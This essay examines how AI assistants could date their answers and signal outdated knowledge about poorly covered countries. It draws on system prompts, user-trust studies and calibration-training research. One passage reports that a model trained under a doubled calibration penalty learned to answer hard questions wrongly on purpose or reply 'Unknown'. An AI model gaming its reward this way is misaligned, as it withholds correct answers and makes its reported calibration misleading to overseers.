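When search is off or finds only old pages, a user who asks about Tarsene relies on the assistant to say how old its information is. Developers now tell their assistants to warn people that an answer may be outdated, but the published instructions are written as if a model's knowledge of every country ended on the same date. A more useful warning would give the date of the model's latest information on the country being discussed. The wording matters too, because people seem to trust an answer most when it includes no comment on certainty.

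### What developers instruct

Anthropic begins every conversation on its website and in its mobile apps with standing instructions called a system prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model one reliable cutoff, the end of June 2026. When a user asks about current officeholders, the model should give its latest information, note that this may be outdated, and point to web search. To avoid fabricating answers, it should also admit when it cannot verify a name or figure, and decline to guess without a real basis.

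Neither rule deals with regional lag. Anthropic tells the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would. Such a person would probably know that Senna governs Tarsene, and could easily find out if not. A model whose knowledge of Tarsene stops in 2023 lacks this fact, and the instruction doesn't indicate that its knowledge of Tarsene may be out of date.

The problem is worst when the user's information is more current than the model's. Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims it cannot check about events after its June 2026 cutoff. But that rule doesn't apply if a user mentions that Senna took office in December 2023, well before the cutoff. The model may then insist that Dubo is still prime minister, much as ChatGPT told a user that the capture of Venezuela's president had not happened.

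Anthropic has kept the rule on officeholders in a later prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer model on 9 November, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), from the same day, repeats the rule for another model, whose cutoff is the end of May. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer apps but not for its work tools, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Other companies that build products on Claude write their own prompts, so some people use the model without any such rule.

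The Opus 5 prompt also contains a manually written correction. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for almost three weeks. This happened after Opus 5's cutoff, so Anthropic describes the suspension in the prompt and tells the model not to deny it.

Developers could use the same method for countries. A list of the world's heads of government would take about 200 short lines, and someone could update it whenever a government changed. It would not help with ministers, visa rules or prices. For those, the developer could at least tell the model that its knowledge of many countries ends before the declared cutoff. Google already declares two dates for some Gemini models but doesn't say which subjects the earlier date applies to.

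OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists outdated information among the causes of uncertainty. Under the spec, a model should express doubt whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and should be more explicit when it is less certain or a mistake would be more serious. It should use everyday phrases such as "if my information is up to date", and give percentages only when asked.

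One of OpenAI's examples, a question about the population of Paraguay, shows how hard it is to judge whether a figure is outdated. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model gives the 2022 census figure, 6,109,644, as the current population. In the approved answer, the assistant searches the web and reports a website's estimate for January 2025, "approximately 6,972,807", which is derived from United Nations data.

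The second figure is 14 per cent higher than the first. Paraguay's population is very unlikely to have grown that much in just over two years, so most of the difference must come from how the figures were calculated, and the older one may well be closer to the truth. The assistant could have given a true and useful answer without searching: "About 6.1 million at the 2022 census."

OpenAI does not claim that its models always follow these rules, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the Spec, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

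### Election notices

Some warnings do not rely on the model's judgement. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that can appear when users of Claude's website ask about voter registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. For that year's American midterm elections, the banner points users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with current information. Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil's elections later that year and hoped to add other countries.

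A banner like this works even if the model cannot detect that its knowledge is old, because a person has decided in advance which questions need a current source. But Anthropic has started with the United States, where the model's knowledge is probably most up to date and search works best. Guinea-Bissau, whose junta postponed a presidential election shortly before the vote, would need a banner more. A banner would also be harder to run there, since Anthropic would have to find a source that is both current and independent of the junta.

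Anthropic also tested whether its models search the web when users ask about elections around the world, but it published results only for the American midterms. Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92 per cent of more than 600 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95 per cent. All three prompts that Anthropic quotes mention 2026, which makes the need for a search fairly obvious. "Who is the prime minister of Tarsene?" contains no such clue, so models could search less often for questions like it.

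### Seven answers to one question

Suppose a user asks that question in December 2026. The model's declared cutoff is January 2026, but its latest information about Tarsene dates from late 2023, just before Senna replaced Dubo. The table lists seven answers the assistant could give, each with invented wording.

| Form of warning | Answer | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "The prime minister is Dubo." (The screen always shows "AI can make mistakes.") | Nothing about this answer in particular |
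| Declared cutoff | "The prime minister is Dubo. My knowledge runs to January 2026." | That Dubo was in office in January 2026, which is false |
| Dated answer | "In late 2023, the prime minister was Dubo." | A true fact and its age |
| Stated probability | "There is about a 22 per cent chance that Dubo is still prime minister." | That somebody else probably governs now |
| Reason tied to the place | "The last name I have is Dubo, but I have little news of Tarsene after 2023, and its prime ministers last about two years." | Why the name is doubtful, and that other answers about Tarsene may be old too |
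| Search | "The prime minister is Senna, according to a government page updated last month." | The current answer and where to confirm it |
| Abstention | "I don't know who governs Tarsene now." | That another source is necessary |

A successful search is clearly best. Among the other forms, the dated answer has the advantage of remaining true. When Senna took office, "The prime minister is Dubo" became false, but "In late 2023, the prime minister was Dubo" did not. The user can also combine the date with what she knows. If she remembers that Tarsene held an election in 2025, she will know that the name needs checking.

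The difference also matters under OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, which puts a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. "I think it's Dubo" is a hedged wrong answer, so the assistant would have done better to decline under this ranking. The dated version is a right answer to a slightly different question, and it gives the user a name to start from.

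It may still be better for an assistant not to answer when an old answer would tempt someone to act on it. A traveller who reads that visitors could buy visas at Tarsene's airport in 2023 may rely on that without checking whether it is still true. Giving her only a link to the embassy would be safer.

The percentage is the most useful form for deciding whether to check an answer, but also the easiest to get badly wrong. With a new prime minister every two years on average, the formula for remembered facts gives Dubo a 22 per cent chance of still being in office after three years. Counting from the model's declared cutoff would reduce the three years to eleven months and raise the result to 63 per cent.

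An answer that gives a date can fail in the same way if the date is the model's declared cutoff. To avoid this, the model would need to identify when its information about Tarsene ends, but Qian and colleagues found that models tend to use the date they treat as their cutoff.

A partial solution is for the assistant to give the date of the latest event it recalls, which is easier than estimating its effective cutoff. For example, it could say, "The latest thing I recall about Dubo's government is its budget of October 2023." The model could still invent the budget, so a developer would have to test such statements before relying on them.

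When an assistant gives a country-specific reason for its uncertainty, the reason should describe the model's information. An assistant that says "The political situation in Tarsene is unclear" presents a gap in its training text as a fact about Tarsene, where everybody may know who is prime minister. "I have little news of Tarsene after 2023" is accurate, and the user can see from it that the next answer about Tarsene needs equal care.

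### How people respond to expressed doubt

How well these warnings work depends on what people do after reading them. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* tested this with three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves.

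On average, people relied on strongly worded replies 65 per cent of the time, from 55 per cent in French to 79 per cent in Japanese. They relied on the model less when it expressed doubt. They relied most on the plain replies that assistants normally give, such as "The answer is", which don't mention certainty. If this also holds for outdated facts, "The prime minister is Dubo" would mislead more people than "I'm certain it's Dubo".

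The researchers also measured how often strong wording is justified. They gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages and told them to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. GPT-4o was wrong in 15.22 per cent of its strongly worded answers, with rates ranging from 11 per cent in English to 18 per cent in Mandarin. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was wrong in 49 per cent of its strongly worded answers.

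The doubts that models expressed were a poor guide to which answers to check. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain than when it hedged, and the two Llama models were about equally accurate either way. A user who checked every answer on which a Llama model hedged would have caught few more errors than one who checked the same number of answers at random. Telling a model to sound less sure helps only if it hedges on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

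The researchers multiplied the error rates by the reliance rates to estimate how often somebody would rely on a wrong answer that sounded certain. For GPT-4o, the estimate was 7.5 per cent in English and 11.7 per cent in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. The participants also never saw an actual answer. Someone who lives in Tarsene would know that the name Dubo was wrong, but a foreign student would not.

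None of the questions tested outdated knowledge, and none of the replies gave a date. Giving reasons in a warning may also not make people more careful. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites one earlier study in which explanations made people rely more on a model, and another in which medium levels of expressed uncertainty increased their trust. Explaining why an answer may be wrong could instead make people rely on the model less, but that would need testing.

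Such a test would be simple to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to the forms of warning in the table and ask them to name the holders of 20 offices, half of which had changed hands after the model's knowledge cutoff. Participants could look up any answer they liked. The best warning would lead people to the most correct names with the fewest searches. The test should include residents of the countries concerned and be run in more than one language.

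### Will people ignore the warnings?

The most common complaint about warnings is that people stop reading them. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to give fewer unnecessary caveats, among other changes, and said it was responding to feedback. Anthropic asks Claude to keep caveats brief, but also wants it to mention that its knowledge may be out of date wherever that knowledge "could be superseded", which would cover a large share of answers.

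The Japanese results may reflect this problem. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in any other language, using weak expressions in 59 per cent of its answers. Yet the Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on one in English. Polite hedging may be so common in Japanese that people no longer take it as a sign of doubt. However, the same people also relied more on strongly worded replies in Japanese, so the way they read hedges may not explain the difference.

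Identical warnings for every country would lose their effect, as a rough calculation shows. In the earlier example, 12 per cent of the names the newer model gave for Belmora's ministers were out of date, compared with 63 per cent for Tarsene's. Suppose that 95 of every 100 questions about ministers concern countries like Belmora and the other 5 concern countries like Tarsene. If the assistant attaches the same warning to all 100 answers, about 15 of them will be outdated. The warning would be unnecessary about six times out of seven, and most users would have learned to skip it before they ever asked about Tarsene.

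If an assistant warned only about countries like Tarsene, 63 per cent of its warnings would be right, but it would miss most of the outdated answers. About 11 of the 15 outdated answers concern countries like Belmora, because people ask about them much more often. The sensible compromise is to put a short date in every answer about something that changes, and to add an explicit warning only when the answer is more likely than not to be outdated. A date takes three or four words, and people have more reason to keep reading it because it differs from answer to answer.

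### Is it fair to sound less sure about poorer countries?

If assistants followed this advice, people who ask about poorer countries would get more hesitant answers than people who ask about rich ones. They would also have to check more of the information themselves, perhaps with fewer current sources. Most of this disadvantage would fall on people who live in the poorer countries.

But leaving out the warning is worse for the same people. Most of the names they get for Tarsene's ministers are still wrong, and they can't tell from the answer. The inequality is in the model's knowledge, and a confident tone hides it. The objection is stronger against a developer who adds the warning and then does nothing to improve the training data or the search results.

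It also applies to warnings that go further than the evidence, such as when the assistant casts doubt on a minister's appointment that it has just confirmed online. An auditor could look for such warnings with the same test that would show whether a country's name alone lowers a model's confidence.

### When a warning casts doubt on a true answer

Even a well-calibrated assistant will sometimes warn about an answer that is still right. It would do so for 37 per cent of its answers about Tarsene's ministers. Usually the user loses no more than a few seconds on a search. The warning does more harm if the user has nowhere to check, or has just heard a false rumour that the government has fallen and takes "this may have changed" as partial confirmation.

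An assistant is less likely to lend support to a rumour that a leader has been replaced if it dates its answer. "In late 2023, the prime minister was Dubo, and I have no later information" gives the rumour less support than "Dubo may no longer be prime minister", although both are compatible with a change of government. If the user mentions the rumour, the assistant should search and, if it finds no report of a change, tell the user the date of the newest page it found.

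Many true answers need no warning that they may be out of date. If Dubo won the 2021 election, that will stay true, and an assistant that adds "this may be outdated" is treating a past event as if it could change. If the assistant is unsure whether it remembers the result correctly, it should say "I'm not certain of the result", so that the user checks the answer instead of looking for a later change that cannot have happened.

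## Training models to judge how old their knowledge is

An assistant can place warnings correctly only if the model can estimate which of its facts are old and likely to have changed. Researchers have trained models in several parts of this ability, but their experiments score all countries together. The results therefore show whether a method helps with outdated or uncertain answers in general, but not whether it would correct for regional lag.

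### Predicting how long a fact lasts

One early method uses a second model to estimate how long each fact stays true. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small language model on statements paired with durations. Some durations were the time from one holder of a post to the next in Wikidata, and others came from news phrases such as "a new 12 month contract". To predict a duration, the model takes a statement with the word "lasting" and two blanks added, and assigns a probability to each of 13 durations.

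As in the formula for remembered facts, they then multiply the answer's original confidence by the chance that the fact has lasted since training.

Zhang and Choi tested this on two question-answering systems from 2018, using 322 questions with answers as of 2021. Nearly half the answers had changed. The adjustment cut the first system's calibration error from 0.27 to 0.13 and the second's from 0.43 to 0.24.

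Much of this improvement came from lowering confidence in every answer. When Zhang and Choi subtracted the same amount from each answer's confidence, keeping the average reduction unchanged, the errors still fell to 0.18 and 0.26. The rest of the gain came from knowing which facts change fast. That was over a third of the gain for the first system but only about an eighth for the second.

In the comparison, GPT-4, which lacked such knowledge, declined to answer 95 per cent of the questions whose answers had changed since 2018, but also 79 per cent of those whose answers had not.

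Models can also learn from newer datasets that label how long answers last. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) has 4,891 questions, each labeled with the expected time until the answer changes and whether it changes at a steady rate. Annotators for *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) marked which questions have lasting answers. They usually treated facts that had held for 20 to 30 years as lasting, but counted "Who is the president?" as changeable because leaders change often. That label is wrong for Equatorial Guinea, which has had the same president since 1979. A regional version of these datasets would need change rates for each country.

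It would also need a separate age for the model's knowledge of each country, whereas Zhang and Choi use three years for every question.

### Dates attached to training text

A model might learn the age of its knowledge more directly if its training text included dates. Dhingra and colleagues tried this in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). According to *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), their approach models dates jointly with text. If every article began with its date, a model could learn that "Dubo" fits articles from 2022 and "Senna" articles from 2025. It might also learn that it has seen hardly any recent articles about Tarsene.

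Training a model to judge the age of its knowledge depends on having the right dates. *DatedGPT* (2026) sorts text into twelve yearly sets, from 2013 to 2024, by the date a crawler downloaded it. This serves its purpose of keeping later text out of each set, but a page from 2019 that a crawler downloaded in 2024 goes into the 2024 set. Training on such dates could teach a model that its old knowledge of Tarsene is recent.

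The yearly sets could, however, help measure regional lag. A researcher could train a model on each set and find the earliest model that outputs a new minister's name. If that model usually came a year after the change for rich countries and three years after it for poor ones, knowledge of poor countries would lag about two years behind knowledge of rich ones. *TiMoE* (2025) would allow a similar test within one system, because it trains separate parts of a model on different periods and switches off those trained on periods after the question's date.

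Training can also make a model use the newer facts it already has. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2's answers fitted 2019 best, although its cutoff was September 2022. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They then selected 5,000 questions that the largest Llama 2 could already sometimes get right and trained it on the answers for 2022.

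Answers were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer and runs up to 100. On new questions, training raised the score against the 2022 answers from 17.2 to 27.9. The score against whichever year's answer fitted best hardly changed, going from 55.9 to 55.4, so the training mostly made the model choose newer answers from those it had already learned. Adding "as of year 2022" to the question, along with five examples, worked almost as well, scoring 27.4.

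Training towards a target year cannot help where the model has never learned the newer answer. Gains were larger on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more visits. If this holds for countries, the training would improve answers about Belmora more than answers about Tarsene, and the regional lag users face would grow.

A second version comes closer to a staleness warning. For each question, Zhao and colleagues found the latest year, up to 2022, whose correct answer appeared among ten of the model's attempts. They then trained the model to begin with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year", followed by that year. The score for 2022 was slightly lower, at 25.7, but the score against any year's answer rose to 57.9. Their main results cover the accuracy of the answers, not of the stated years, so they don't show whether a user could trust the stated year.

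The procedure also misdates posts that rarely change hands. A leader in office since 2009 would get the label 2022, however old the model's information is. Zhao and colleagues largely avoid this by using facts that change often. A regional version would have to take the date from other facts about the same country.

A model may also learn to state a date without using it. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to change which year models treat as the current one. In 94.6 per cent of attempts, an instruction changed the year that models stated, but it changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7 per cent. Fine-tuning on text with shifted dates made the verb tenses match the intended year in only one of eight models. A developer who trains a model to say "my information on Tarsene ends in 2023" should therefore check that the model also becomes less confident about who Tarsene's ministers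 are.

### Teaching a model to decline

Training a model to abstain usually starts with sorting questions by whether it knows the answers. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) labels a question "known" if the model answered it correctly before the training and "unknown" otherwise. The trained model should stay accurate on known questions and decline unknown ones. The model's answer "Dubo" is now wrong, so this scheme would teach it to decline questions about Tarsene's government, even though it could have said who led that government in 2023.

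In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline questions about time when the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer. One question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, when she was between marriages. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, a correct answer earned up to 2, and declining an answerable question earned nothing.

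Under these rules, a model that is sure a question has an answer gains nothing by declining, even if it is unsure what the answer is. Tarsene always has a prime minister or another leader, so this reward would encourage a model to name one. The training teaches models to detect when a passage lacks an answer, which is a different skill from detecting when their own knowledge is old.

The experiments still offer a warning about training data. When 12.4 per cent of the questions had no answer, the model rarely declined to answer. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50 per cent, it declined every question. The skill also did not carry over to a general reading test with 1,531 unanswerable questions. Before training, a small Qwen model correctly declined 1,266 of these, though it also declined many answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier questions about time, it correctly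 declined 11.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) trains models on pairs of good and bad replies about invented events. The model's stated cutoff is December 2035. For an event dated 2036 or later, the good reply is that the event falls after the cutoff. For an invented event between 2030 and 2035, the good reply is that the model has no record of it. The bad reply invents details.

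This teaches a model to compare the date in a question with one cutoff for the whole world. If a user asked about Senna taking office in December 2023, a model with a January 2026 cutoff would reply that it had no record of the event. The reply is honest, but the user could easily take it to mean the event never happened.

Models can mistake a gap in their own knowledge for a lack of public information. *SEAT* (2025) includes a model's reply to a question about the role that Rosen Zhelyazkov took on 16 January 2025, after the model's cutoff. He had become prime minister of Bulgaria, but the model couldn't find anything and suggested that the information might be "not publicly available". A good training example would give the age of the model's knowledge as the reason it had no answer.

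### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence as well and subtract a penalty for misjudging it:

reward = y − (q − y)²

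Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong one with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong one with no confidence earns 0.

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states that chance as q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the answer's real chance of being right. The table uses the earlier figures for Belmora's and Tarsene's ministers.

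| Stated confidence | Average reward, Belmora (p = 0.88) | Average reward, Tarsene (p = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 0.625 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.76 | −0.26 |

The best reward available, p², also rises with the chance that the answer is right. The model therefore gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would always earn 0.

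Other penalties lack this property. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines several, including one that doubles the penalty. With p = 0.37, an honest answer would earn −0.10 on average under the doubled penalty, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose. This happens whenever p is below one half, or below about 0.65 with a common logarithmic penalty.

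In their experiments, a small Qwen model learned to exploit the doubled penalty, mostly on hard questions. On questions from which the researchers had removed some of the evidence, its accuracy was 53 per cent on easy questions and 10 per cent on hard ones, compared with 63 and 21 per cent under the ordinary reward and 63 and 20 per cent under the single penalty. The model sometimes replied only "Unknown", with zero confidence.

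If a model knows Belmora well and Tarsene badly, the wrong penalty could lead it to keep answering questions about Belmora but stop answering questions about Tarsene. Its calibration would look excellent for both countries, even though it would be withholding the Tarsene names it knew.

The single penalty works well on familiar tasks. Damani and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions, then tested the model on similar ones. The model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was only a point lower. On six unfamiliar question sets, the error was 0.21, lower than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still large.

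Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also ask the model how confident it is in its reasoning. They penalise any gap between that confidence and its confidence in the answer when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. After training on mathematics, two models had calibration errors of 0.16 and 0.17 on unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.20 and 0.22 under Damani and colleagues' reward. The gain may be smaller for questions about officeholders, because recalling a minister's name involves little reasoning.

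### A proposal for training by region

None of these studies trains or tests confidence by region, so the design below is a proposal. It combines dated answers with Damani and colleagues' reward.

The training examples would be facts with known dates from many countries, on subjects such as ministers, visa rules, fees and prices. A developer could collect them in the same way as the matched changes of officeholder used to measure regional lag, but would need different facts for training and testing. The examples should include offices that rarely change hands in poor countries and offices that often change hands in rich ones.

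The developer would then ask the model each question several times, with search turned off, and record whether each answer was current, outdated or fabricated. These labels have to come from the model's own answers rather than from its declared cutoff, which Elbadry and colleagues used.

In a first stage, the model would learn to date its answers, as in "In late 2023, the prime minister was Dubo." The date would come from the model's effective cutoff for a group of similar countries, estimated from many facts. The training answer should not name Senna because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, training a model on facts it doesn't know can encourage it to invent others.

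In a second stage, the model would state its confidence that the answer still holds and receive the reward described above. The assistant would add an explicit warning whenever that confidence fell below 50%.

The two stages need different mixtures of facts. The first should contain enough changed and unchanged facts from every region that the model doesn't learn a single form of reply for each country. The second should keep the real proportions of changed and unchanged facts. If 63 per cent of Tarsene's facts have changed but the developer trains on equal numbers of each, the model will learn a confidence of 0.5 that a fact still holds, when it should learn 0.37.

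Real proportions within each country do not require real proportions between countries. Suppose 95 of every 100 training questions concern countries like Belmora, and the model states a confidence of 0.88 for everything. Its error on Tarsene, (0.88 − 0.37)², is 0.26, but this adds only 0.013 to the average over all questions. Training would have little reason to correct it. The developer could therefore add a penalty for the worst region:

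training score = average reward − w × largest regional error

The weight w sets how much the worst region counts in the score. With w = 1, correcting the confidence on Tarsene would improve the score by about 0.27 instead of 0.013. This need not worsen the result for Belmora, since a model can state 0.88 for one country and 0.37 for the other. Regions would have to be large groups of countries, because if 200 countries were scored separately on small samples, the worst might be worst by chance.

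### Scoring the warnings

Evaluators need at least three scores for each region: the share of outdated answers given without a warning, the share of still-correct facts given with an unnecessary warning, and the share of previously correct answers lost because the model now declines to answer. The table gives invented results for 100 ministers in each country after training. Before training, the model answered every question and gave 88 current names for Belmora and 37 for Tarsene.

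| | Belmora | Tarsene |
|---|---|---|
| Current names: no warning / warning / declined | 80 / 6 / 2 | 10 / 21 / 6 |
| Outdated names: no warning / warning / declined | 5 / 6 / 1 | 9 / 44 / 10 |
| Outdated answers without a warning | 5 of 12 (42%) | 9 of 63 (14%) |
| Needless warnings | 6 of 88 (7%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Correct answers lost to abstention | 2 of 88 (2%) | 6 of 37 (16%) |

Across both countries, the model fails to warn about 19 per cent of the outdated names and warns needlessly about 22 per cent of the current ones. Neither country matches these averages, because the model warns too rarely in Belmora and warns about most of the current names in Tarsene.

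Only explicit warnings count in this table. Every answer would carry a date, so counting dates as warnings would give the model a perfect score on outdated names. The examiner should check whether each name was correct on the date the model gave. "In January 2026, the prime minister was Dubo" would fail because Dubo was not prime minister then.

The 42 per cent figure for Belmora is based on 12 names and has a standard error of 14 points. An examiner would need to add more Belmoran posts whose holders had changed, and report the results for those added posts separately from the natural sample.

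### How the training could go wrong

The easiest thing for the model to learn is to hedge whenever a country is poor. The invented results suggest that this has happened. Among the Tarsene answers that the model did not decline, 83 per cent of the outdated names carry a warning, but so do 68 per cent of the current ones. For Belmora, the shares are 55 and 7 per cent. The warnings about Tarsene mostly reflect the country and are a weak sign that a particular name is outdated.

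That is not always a fault, since the model may be unable to tell which of Tarsene's ministers are still in office. The test should therefore include facts that change at very different rates, such as the capital, a long-serving president and the price of petrol. A model that hedges on all three has learned the shortcut. Training examples that keep the dated evidence and turnover the same but change the country's name would make the shortcut less useful.

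The labels also go out of date. If the next model has learned about Senna, the old training examples would teach it to doubt a name it knows and to give 2023 as the date of its information. The developer can reuse the questions but has to update the answer key and ask the new model all of them again. Ten attempts at each of 20,000 questions would produce 200,000 short answers, which is a small job compared with training a model.

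Even for a single model, the right level of confidence falls over the time people use it. For Belmora's ministers, it would fall from 0.88 to 0.61 in eighteen months. The model therefore needs today's date in the conversation and training examples in which its knowledge has different ages. A developer who trains a model four months after its cutoff has only four months of later changes to use. Tests on older models could show how fast answers go out of date over longer periods, and the developer could estimate the rest with the formula for remembered facts.

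A third danger is that the gains disappear in countries missing from the training examples. Damani and colleagues measured an error of 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones, so the loss can be large, though a new country is a smaller change than a new kind of task. To measure the loss, the developer should keep some countries out of the training altogether. Keeping out a few posts in each country isn't enough, because the model could still learn how confident to be from the country's name.

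### Fresher text as an alternative

A developer could spend the same effort on newer text about Tarsene. Where such text exists, this is the better remedy, because it gives users the current minister's name, while confidence training only tells them that the old name is doubtful. If newer text reduced the age of the model's knowledge of Tarsene from two years to six months, 78 per cent of the ministers it named would still be in office, up from 37 per cent.

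But new text also goes out of date, and a year later the 78 per cent would have fallen to 47. For some countries, there may be too little recent text to collect.

Adding newer text to a search collection doesn't necessarily make confidence reliable. Zhang and Choi replaced one system's 2018 copy of Wikipedia with a 2021 copy. The system's accuracy on the 2021 questions rose only from 17.1 to 19.6 per cent, and its calibration error fell from 0.43 to 0.37. Adjusting its confidence while keeping the old copy had reduced the error to 0.24. The system had learned to answer from 2018 data, which may be why the newer pages helped so little.

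A system combining the two approaches searched the newer Wikipedia when a fact had at least an even chance of having changed, and otherwise answered from memory. It searched for 46 per cent of the questions and got 20.5 per cent right, slightly more than when searching for all of them.

Further training on new facts can make a model less likely to admit ignorance, a problem that *SEAT* addresses. A developer who also wants to train the model's confidence should therefore do so after adding the new text, with labels from the updated model.
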